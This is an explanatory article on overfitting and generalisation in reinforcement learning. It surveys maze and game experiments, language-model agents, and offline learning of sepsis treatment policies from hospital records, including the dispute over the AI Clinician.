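# Overfitting and generalisation in reinforcement learning for healthcare and finance

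## What it means for a trained agent to overfit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. The program is called an agent, and its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a simulator, a patient or a market. Such agents have beaten elite human Go players, and researchers have built others to choose drug doses and trade securities. An agent overfits when it learns features of its training data or environments that do not hold elsewhere. It then scores well in training but does worse, sometimes far worse, on new patients or new prices. An agent generalises to the extent that its performance carries over to new data or environments.

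### Agents, rewards and policies

One hypothetical agent sets the rate of a blood-pressure drug for a patient in an intensive care unit every four hours. The state is the information that describes the patient at that moment, such as blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and the doses so far. The action is the new dose. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula the designers chose in advance. The formula might give a small penalty whenever the patient's blood pressure falls too low and a large bonus if the patient leaves the unit alive. One patient's stay is one episode.

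A trading agent's state consists of recent prices and the agent's current holdings. Its actions are to buy, sell or wait, and its reward is the change in the account's value after trading costs. An episode might be one year of trading.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can assign a single action to each state or give each possible action a probability. In small problems, the rule fits in a table. A patient's condition has far too many possible values for that, so developers now mostly use a neural network, a large adjustable formula, to compute the action or its value. Reinforcement learning that uses neural networks in this way is called deep reinforcement learning.

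Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose to set how much future rewards count. Suppose a dose causes an immediate side effect worth −1 and a recovery worth +10 three steps later, while doing nothing earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the dose returns −1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 6.29, so it is better than doing nothing. With γ = 0.3, the same dose for the same patient returns −0.73, so doing nothing is better.

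A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy from then on. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) explains that an agent with correct Q-values for the best possible policy needs only to pick the action with the highest one. Many algorithms learn these values step by step, moving the current estimate a little towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the next state.

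### Learning by trial and learning from records

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, such as X-ray images with a radiologist's diagnosis. A reinforcement learning agent is not given the correct action, so it has to learn by trial. It must keep trying actions that look second-best, because its early estimates may be wrong. In a video game this uses only computing time, but Bista notes that a medical system cannot test dangerous treatments at random.

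The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, for which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a widely used formulation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The agent trains on a dataset collected once, under what they call a behaviour policy, and doesn't act in the environment until training is over. For the dosing agent, the behaviour policy is the clinicians' own practice, and each entry in the dataset records a state, the dose the clinicians gave, the reward and the next state. The agent never finds out what would have happened under a dose that nobody gave.

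A trading agent often trains by replaying a fixed record of past prices, although this looks like trial and error because the agent can buy and sell as it likes.

### The generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss between training and use with a subtraction:

generalisation gap = average return in the training environments − average return in unseen environments

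"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the unseen environments before the test. In medicine, the survey treats each patient as a separate environment because patients differ in how they respond to treatment and in which measurements they supply. Suppose developers train two dosing policies on 200 simulated patients, add a third that picks doses at random, and test all three on 1,000 new patients.

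| Policy | Average return, training patients | Average return, new patients | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| C (random doses) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Policy C has the smallest gap but is useless, which is why Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone. They recommend judging policies first by their return in unseen environments, where A leads. They also see a case for something like B. Its result barely changed between the two groups, so a hospital would have better grounds for expecting its training score to hold up somewhere new. The comparison depends on the new patients being about as hard to treat as the old ones, because an easier test group can hide overfitting altogether.

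### Three causes of a disappointing result

A policy can perform worse than expected because it was trained on too few situations, because the situations it faces in use are of a different kind from those in training, or because its original score was inaccurate. Each problem needs a different fix, so it is important to identify the cause.

François-Lavet and colleagues use a grid of nine squares to illustrate the shortage of training situations. The agent starts in the middle and always collects a reward of 0.6 if it walks off the left edge. If it tries to leave by the right edge, it succeeds only one time in four and then collects 1. Going left is better because it yields 0.6 every three steps, while going right yields 1 every six steps on average.

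Suppose the agent now learns from a record that contains exactly one try of each action in each square. Three squares lie along the right edge, and the chance that at least one of those three tries succeeded is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. An action that succeeded on its only try appears in the record as one that always succeeds. An agent that trusts the record therefore goes right, expecting the reward of 1 every three or four steps, but collects it only every six or seven. The environment is the same one that produced the record. The agent has fitted a chance result in a small sample, and more tries would have corrected the error.

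The same paper splits the shortfall of a learned policy into two parts. The first would remain even with unlimited data, because the method is too crude for the task. The second, called overfitting, comes from having limited data. A simpler model usually overfits less but makes the first part larger, so developers have to balance the two.

More data of the same sort will not help under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ in kind from those in training. New patients at the same hospital in the same year come from roughly the same source as the training patients, unlike patients at a hospital with different staffing and record-keeping habits. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that models from a single institution often generalise poorly to other populations and care settings. The shift can also be in how the agent's advice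 is carried out. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), which deals with chronic disease, describes a policy that recommends stronger medication that the clinic cannot deliver, or sends an alert on which no clinician acts. A new rule about short selling could have a comparable effect on a trading agent.

A policy's score can overstate how well it treats even the training patients, and the reward may be the cause. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging patients too early. A policy that did so might score 8 on both training and new patients, a generalisation gap of zero, even though the patients fared badly under it.

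Value estimates can also be too high. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) traces part of this error to the step in which an algorithm takes the largest of several uncertain Q-values. Suppose two doses are both truly worth 5, and each estimate independently comes out at 4 or 6 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 6 in three cases out of four, so it averages 5.5. The algorithm then uses that figure to update the values of earlier states, which spreads the error. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the example this brings the average back to 5, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen reward.

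### Why a training score hides overfitting

In supervised learning, developers routinely check for overfitting by setting aside part of the data, training on the rest and reporting the score on the part they set aside. A program that merely stored every training X-ray with its diagnosis would get all of those right but fail on the X-rays set aside, which would reveal the overfitting.

Reinforcement learning developed without a separate testing stage. Its formal goal is to collect as much reward as possible in a given environment, which does not require one. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) observed in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly reported scores from the same environments in which their agents had trained. Kirk and colleagues made the same criticism of two of the field's standard tests, Atari video games and the physics simulator MuJoCo.

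Testing an agent in its training environment is reasonable for a game, if the aim is to win that game. But a dosing agent will always treat different patients from those it trained on. When the training and test environments are identical, the generalisation gap is zero by definition, whatever the agent has learned. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended keeping training and test data separate, even in environments with a lot of randomness.

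A separate test set mainly shows whether the agent can handle new cases from the same source. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on four sets of questions. They trained some models on the usual training questions and deliberately trained others on the test questions. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, the larger model scored 75.2% after learning from the training questions and 75.6% after learning from the test questions.

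A difference that small could mean that the honest model had learned the material. The stress tests provide stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues changed the kind of problem, models with good benchmark scores did poorly. In mathematics, models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that most language models acting as agents improved in environments where they had not trained, though by less than in the ones they had trained in, and that some got worse. After training in BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks on a grid, the scores of models with seven billion parameters fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

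### Why medicine and finance are hard cases

The usual remedy for overfitting is more training in more varied situations, but healthcare and finance both limit this. Zhao writes that most reinforcement learning for healthcare is offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. The agent can learn only from the treatments that clinicians happened to give, so a treatment they rarely gave stays rare in the data. The records are also subject to confounding, a bias that arises because sicker patients receive different treatment.

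In finance, the obstacle is that a market has only one history. A firm can experiment with small sums, and it has plenty of data. Twenty years of daily prices for 500 shares come to about 2.5 million prices. But those shares went through the same few crises together, and no one can rerun 2008 with different chance events to see whether a policy that survived it would do so again.

A hospital can set aside a random tenth of its patients to test an agent, but a developer of trading agents normally has to set aside a stretch of time. A poor result on that period is ambiguous, because the agent may have memorised the earlier years or the market may have changed. Developers who try many strategies in a backtest, a simulation on past prices, also risk picking one that did best by luck.

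An agent's actions change the states it encounters next. A model that predicts deaths has to be accurate on new patients, but a treatment policy, as Zhao argues, has to work in the states that its own actions bring about. A dosing agent that gives much less of a drug than clinicians did will soon face patients in conditions that clinicians rarely allowed to arise. The further it departs from past practice, the more of its behaviour is untested. In a market, a large buy order raises the price, but historical prices do not show how the market would have reacted to orders the agent never placed.

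A bad policy in healthcare or finance can harm a patient or lose somebody's savings, whereas in a video game it only loses the game, and the developer can start again. A single bad outcome is also weak evidence against a policy, since patients die under good treatment and sound trades lose money. In medicine, at least, few agents have been used on patients. *Beyond Prediction* describes real-world deployment as limited, and Zhao finds that most of the literature consists of policies developed on past data.

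In 2018, Zhang and colleagues warned that deep reinforcement learning was moving into critical fields, including healthcare and finance, while systematic study of how trained agents generalise lagged behind work on new algorithms and applications. They wanted this generalisation to be understood before agents were deployed, because a high training score might not reflect performance on unseen cases, even statistically similar ones. They trained agents in computer-generated mazes to measure how far performance on training and unseen cases could differ.

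## How agents memorise their training environments

Zhang and colleagues built small grid mazes, each containing five objects. Two diamonds add 1 point each, a bomb and a thunderbolt subtract 1 point each, and a key adds 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that has not taken the key within 200 steps loses 1 point, and each attempt to walk into a wall subtracts 0.01. A perfect episode, in which the agent collects both diamonds and then the key, scores 2.1 in every maze, so scores are easy to compare. The easiest version is an empty 9 by 9 room. Two harder versions are 13 by 13, one with eight scattered blocks and the other with walls that form tunnels.

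Each maze, or level, comes from a number called a seed, which fixes the position of everything in it. The researchers drew separate pools of seeds for training and testing, and trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Four copies of an agent played the training levels in parallel and sent back gradients, the adjustments to the network they shared. A fifth copy, the test worker, repeatedly fetched the latest version of the network and played the test levels with it but sent back no gradients, so the test levels had no influence on what the agent learned. This let the researchers follow the training and test scores as the agent learned.

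In the empty room, the best agents with convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, always had a perfect training score of 2.1, whether they trained on 10 levels or 10,000. On test levels they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000, so the training score could not be used to predict which agents would fail. One agent trained on ten tunnel mazes was tested in an unseen maze, where it took an object close to its starting point, then stayed in the same corner until time ran out. Stopping the training earlier would not have helped much, since only a few agents got worse on the test levels as training went on.

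### Rewards that an agent can only memorise

There was some reason to doubt that these agents could memorise much, because reinforcement learning networks are usually smaller than those in supervised learning and an agent passes through many different states in each level. To measure this capacity directly, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with a set probability. The flips stayed the same whenever a level came up again, and the test levels kept their ordinary rewards.

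When the probability is 50%, a diamond is as likely to subtract a point as to add one, so there is no rule about diamonds to learn. An agent can score well only by recognising the particular maze and remembering which of its objects add points. The table gives the average training and test scores, in that order, of the top three convolutional agents in the empty room.

| Training levels | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 50% flipped |
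|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With up to 1,000 levels, the agents scored almost perfectly even though the rewards were effectively random. At 10,000 levels, the networks began to run out of capacity and the training score fell to 1.2. Reaching that score still takes a lot of memorising, because an untrained agent's expected score is below zero.

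The 20% column is closer to real data, which mixes a genuine pattern with chance. Increasing the number of training levels from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the training score from 2.0 to 1.6 but raised the test score from 1.1 to 1.5. The larger set was too big to memorise, so the agents did better on new mazes. A developer who chose between the agents by training score would have picked the one that did worse on the test.

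### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers who tested agents in their training environments knew that this could inflate the agents' scores. An algorithm called Brute searches for a fixed sequence of actions that scores well and then replays it without looking at the screen. By 2015 it had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. A little randomness is enough to make a fixed sequence fail, so researchers began adding some to their tests as a partial safeguard.

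Zhang and colleagues tried two common ways of adding randomness. A random start puts the agent on a different square of the same maze. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In these experiments, this happened 25% of the time.

Neither sticky actions nor random starts prevented overfitting when the researchers used them during training. Random starts improved the test scores a little, but the agents still fitted mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. The methods also failed to detect overfitting in trained agents, since agents that failed on the test levels kept high scores on their training levels when the researchers added either method or both.

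The recorded routes suggest that memorised behaviour survives sticky actions because a sticky action pushes the agent just one square off its path, usually to a square it visited in training. The agent carries on from there, so its memory works like a lookup table that tolerates small errors. One agent trained on ten levels still collected the full reward when the environment carried out its previous choice instead of its current one 99% of the time, because the right move for one square is usually a good move for the next.

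Random starts are a harder test, and they did reveal that agent's memorisation. It got stuck in a maze it could otherwise solve when it began in an unfamiliar spot. But random starts missed the memorisation in another agent, which had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards. This second agent had memorised the value of each object, which stayed the same when the starting point moved, and it had trained on enough mazes to find its way from a new spot. Relying on random starts to test generalisation is like adding small errors to the training patients' blood results in a hospital and treating the outcome as a test on new patients.

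### Built-in preferences

These networks can memorise 1,000 random mazes, yet they still learn the real rule when there is one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendencies built into a network's design before training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, so it tends to treat a diamond the same way wherever it lies, which is correct in the ordinary mazes. A dense network has separate connections for every square, so it has to learn about diamonds square by square.

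The researchers compared both designs with a larger convolutional network. These are again averages for the top three agents in the empty room.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, test score: dense | Convolutional | Large convolutional | Random rewards (50%), training score: dense | Convolutional | Large convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
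| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The large convolutional network memorised the most, but it also did at least as well as the dense network on new mazes at every training size. An agent with a large capacity to memorise therefore does not necessarily overfit, and using a smaller network does not necessarily reduce the risk.

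This explanation is still loose. The researchers knew the rule of their own mazes and could see which design suited it, but they had no formal way to measure the match in a new problem. Even a suitable design did not make up for having only ten levels. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes generalising from a handful of environments as impossible without enough structure and prior information, and suggests building in knowledge of how the environment behaves. For a dosing agent, that might be how fast the body clears a drug.

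### How much variety is enough

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) asked how many levels an agent must train on before it stops overfitting. Their main environment was CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. They also tested agents in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the squares around it and must remember where it has been. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in training, then in testing.

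| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

When trained on 100 levels, both CoinRun networks solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. The larger network came close to its best test result when trained on about 4,000 levels. In RandomMazes, which looks simpler, the gap between training and test performance nearly closed only at 64,000 training levels.

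Other tasks need far less training variety. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied simulated physical tasks in which each seed sets a different starting situation. Agents needed around ten training seeds to generalise in Acrobot, where they swing up a two-link pendulum, and five in Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box. When the researchers added four decoy boxes to Thrower and told the agent which box counted, it overfitted even with 100 seeds. They also had agents uncover a hidden picture piece by piece and name what it showed. With real images, agents still did better in training than in testing, even with 10,000 training pictures.

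Their randomised-reward test showed less memorisation than the mazes did. The agents easily memorised random rewards with one seed but mostly could not with 100, where they learned the true reward instead as long as enough of it remained.

An agent that copes with new starting situations can still be fragile in other ways. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau tested agents on the Thrower task with unseen seeds, which set the starting situation. Agents trained on five seeds scored about −52 and agents trained on 100 scored about −50, where a score nearer zero is better. When they added random error to what the agents observed, the scores fell to −106 and −94 at the highest level they tried. Training on more varied starting situations did little to prepare the agents for this error, which matters for hospitals because measurements there are often imprecise.

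When more levels are not available, developers can use regularisation, a group of methods that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tried four of these methods on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and rescaled the signals between its layers (batch normalisation). They also covered random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles, a form of data augmentation, which alters the training data without changing the task. Each method improved the results on new levels. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using one, so they may all address much the same weakness. Switching to the larger network raised the test result at 500 levels from 70.5% to 80.3%.

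Extra randomness helped more than any of the four methods. Cobbe and colleagues sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one or, in separate runs, rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied. Most of the apparent conflict with the maze study comes from how the researchers used the randomness. In CoinRun, they trained with it and then measured the effect on separate levels. The maze researchers also found a small benefit from training with random starts. Their stronger warning was against adding randomness to the training levels and calling the result a test, and the CoinRun results don't support doing that. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary between environments and to be smaller where events are already unpredictable, as they are in medicine and markets.

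### When the problem is unstable training

Some failures that look like overfitting have another cause. In many algorithms, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. The actor improves by following the critic's gradients. Larger networks often did worse in this arrangement, and overfitting seemed a likely explanation because agents have little data early in training. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested that explanation in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*.

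A network that overfits should match its training data more closely as it gets larger. In a task where the agent swings up a pole, the larger critic's error on its training data instead rose sharply, and its gradients grew and spiked. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that the problem was unstable training rather than overfitting. Their remedy, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can amplify its input. With it, deep networks learned steadily and did better on nearly all of 15 control tasks, without extra data. They measured the critic's error on only one task, but the remedy's success across so many tasks is good support for the diagnosis.

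Agents that update their networks many times for each new piece of experience often stop learning. Earlier researchers had suggested that these agents overfit their first experiences. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found that the agents' Q-values had become far too high, even for actions in the data. A simple normalisation of the network let the agents keep learning.

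The best evidence on the other side comes from Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They studied the same problem of too many updates and ruled out some explanations one at a time. To rule out poor exploration as the cause, they trained every agent on the same recorded data. They then shuffled the data so that its distribution no longer changed during training. The agents that made the most updates still performed worst.

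Li and colleagues set aside some of the recorded steps and measured the temporal-difference error on them, which is the mismatch between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They used this error to choose among four update rates and ranked each choice from 1 (best) to 4. In a simulated swimming task, the average rank was 1.36, compared with 2.44 when they chose by the error on the training data. Across seven tasks, the averages were closer, at 1.61 and 1.70. They say that a high error on held-out data doesn't prove overfitting, because it may have other causes, including inflated Q-values for actions missing from the data.

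This dispute doesn't affect the maze results, because it concerns agents that perform poorly in the environment where they train. The maze agents scored a perfect 2.1 in training, so the optimisation had worked. Checking the training score first can therefore help a developer choose a remedy. If it is low, the cause may be instability, and a smaller network or data from more patients might not fix it. If it is high but the score on new cases is low, the agent has overfitted or the new cases differ in kind from the training cases.

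### Recent results in games

Testing agents on levels they have not trained on has become normal in at least one part of the field. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) checked twelve published codebases for ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and found that eleven do this. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes generated levels as a proven way to get agents to generalise across a range of levels.

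Agents still overfit. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each game and compared them with a policy that acts at random. In Heist, the agents did no better than the random policy on new levels after 8 million steps. Training for 25 million steps raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random policy's 3.54, but did not change their return on new levels.

The comparison also showed that a policy's score can depend on how its actions are chosen. A policy that gives each action a probability can draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels when they drew actions at random in this way and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one, while random play scored 1.17. If a hospital tested a dosing policy with one method and used it with the other,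 the test would be a poor guide to what patients received.

### Language models as agents

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which already have broad knowledge from huge amounts of text. This knowledge helps them to some extent in new environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a model with seven billion parameters was trained only on the easier tasks in a simulated online shop, and its score on the harder ones rose by 60 points.

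Gains carried over much less to other environments. Across five environments, models of that size improved by an average of about 41 points where they had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. The worst result came from the model that trained in the BabyAI grid world and was then tested in the shop. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the shop does not, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. Training on several environments, together or in sequence, gave better results overall.

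In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model some preparatory training, continued with reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. All twelve scores in the unfamiliar environments fell below the starting point. Training on household tasks, for example, raised success there by 61 percentage points but cut success in the online shop from 38% to 31%. The two studies used different models and preparation, which may explain why one found small gains and the other found losses. In both, most of the improvement was limited to the training environment.

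Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training text, the same idea as the coloured rectangles in CoinRun. For a model trained in the online shop, these details raised overall success in the other environments by about a third compared with training on the plain text. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments. Realism mattered less than one might expect, since training on an abstract box-pushing puzzle preserved more general ability than training in the household simulator. The researchers call this evidence indicative because they had only four environments to compare.

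Training can also narrow what a model tries. According to *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), reinforcement learning in unfamiliar puzzles such as Sudoku made a single attempt slightly more likely to succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. Results are better for question answering and writing. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites evidence that training on mathematics improves models in many other subjects, and that the model DeepSeek-R1 became good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning concerned reasoning.

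In a modern counterpart to the randomised-reward test, some researchers had reported that Qwen2.5, a family of language models, improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had been trained on the test problems. They gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard benchmark, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's rate was zero.

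When Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, they found that only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5's performance. This counts against another explanation, that the model is so good at mathematics that any training brings its ability out, because random rewards should then have worked too. Unlike the maze agents, the model had memorised the material before reinforcement learning began, and random rewards only helped it recall that material. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that researchers should separate remembering an answer from learning how to answer. A trading agent built on a language model raises the same concern, because the model may have read about the years on which its developers test it.

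### From mazes to hospitals and markets

The maze study's central result was that an agent can score perfectly in training and fail completely on new cases. This has held up, and the Heist agents show the same pattern eight years later. Varied training is still the best-supported remedy, while regularisation gives smaller gains that depend on the task. The complaint that researchers do not test on separate levels is out of date for ProcGen, but may still apply to other kinds of agent.

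The maze experiments show that an agent can memorise its training environments without any sign of it during training. A network that can memorise random rewards for 1,000 mazes could plausibly memorise the outcomes of 1,000 patients, some of whom recovered or died for reasons that were never recorded. Chance affects market prices even more, so a trading agent's situation may be closer to the mazes with 40% or 50% of the rewards flipped than to the ordinary mazes.

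The number of training situations that sufficed ranged from five in Thrower to about 64,000 in RandomMazes, and there is no way to convert either figure into the number of patients or years of prices needed to train an agent. The results are optimistic in that the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, whereas a new hospital or a new decade in the market may follow different rules. An average over test cases can also hide rare disasters, so developers have to search for those separately.

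A maze program can easily add variety by generating another 10,000 levels. But a hospital can generate patients only in a simulator, which may model them inaccurately, and its records cover only the treatments that clinicians chose.

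## Learning treatment decisions from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. In intensive care, doctors support a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses are still uncertain, and practice varies widely. Hospitals keep detailed records of what they gave and who survived, so researchers have often used sepsis to test offline reinforcement learning. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known agent trained this way.

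### From records to recommended doses

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers used 17,083 admissions of patients with sepsis and trained the agent on a random 80% of them, or 13,666. They tested it separately on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. Imperial College London said in a news item, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (2018), that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That figure is the total for both databases, but the agent learned its policy from about a seventh of it.

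For each patient, the researchers took up to 72 hours of data from around the estimated start of sepsis and divided it into four-hour windows. Each window contained 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and fluids received. When a variable had several readings in a window, the researchers averaged them, or added them up for quantities such as urine output.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar readings, and each group became one state. The action was the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor that the patient received within the window. Each had five levels, one for none and four for increasing amounts, giving 25 combinations. A patient's stay became a short chain, such as state 40, action 7, state 212, action 3. The only reward came at the end of the chain and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission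 and −100 if not. With a discount factor of 0.99, a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one.

To model how patients respond to treatment, the researchers counted transitions between states. If 50 patients in state 40 received action 7, and ten of them were in state 212 four hours later, that transition had a probability of 20% in the model. As a safety measure, the researchers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used a standard method called policy iteration to find the action in each state with the highest expected return in the model. They built 500 such models from different selections and clusterings of the Boston patients, and kept the policy with the highest cautious estimate of expected return on the remaining patients.

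On the second database, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of this policy at 84.5 and that of the clinicians' policy at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the agent's choices were on average reliably better than the clinicians'. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the agent's recommendations.

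### A policy of no drugs beats the doctors

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues had estimated the value of a policy that never gives either treatment. In most of their 500 models, this policy scored higher than the clinicians, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Unless doctors were doing septic patients more harm than good, something was wrong with the models or the method for estimating a policy's value.

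Jeter and colleagues did not have access to the original code, so they built their own version, using one-hour windows and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg for hours while their agent recommended no treatment. They thought this was partly because the agent received no reward for keeping blood pressure up, and so had little opportunity to learn what vasopressors do.

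In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that a different model, trained on a small part of the data, could not show how theirs behaved, and that a single patient was weak evidence. That patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. Komorowski and colleagues also defended using survival as the reward, because treatments that improve short-term measures, such as blood pressure or urine output, can worsen long-term survival.

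They attributed the no-drug policy's score to a bias in the estimation method, which counts only patients whose real treatment agreed with the policy, because the patients who received no drugs were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

The reply is convincing about the re-creation, which differed too much from the original to test it, but less convincing about the score. It shows that the agent had not simply learned to withhold drugs. However, even according to the reply, the method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent's doses were better. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and would first need testing on new patients.

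### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

The link between severity and treatment distorts learning as well as evaluation. Levine and colleagues point out that a naive agent might conclude that any drug can cause death, because doctors do not prescribe drugs to healthy people. In the following invented records of 2,000 patients, a drug lowers mortality among both mild and severe cases.

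| | Received the drug | Of these, died | No drug | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Severe cases | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 364 (36%) | 1,000 | 95 (10%) |

If the agent's state includes severity, the agent compares patients within each row and learns to give the drug. Without severity, it can learn only from the bottom row, where the drug appears to almost quadruple the death rate, so it learns to withhold the drug.

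Hospital data fall somewhere between these cases. The AI Clinician's 48 variables covered much of what makes a patient severely ill, but doctors also act on scans, surgical history and what they see at the bedside. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge. Information about severity can also be lost when the AI Clinician reduces a patient's 48 variables to one of 750 states.

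Gottesman and colleagues trained agents on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. The resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ-failure scores, the patients most likely to die. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There were hardly any records of patients that ill going without treatment, so the data contained little evidence against minimal treatment, and the algorithm rated it above aggressive treatment.

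They also examined the kind of evidence used to claim that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. They plotted mortality against the difference between their own agent's recommended dose and the dose each patient received. The curve was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the two doses matched. But they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

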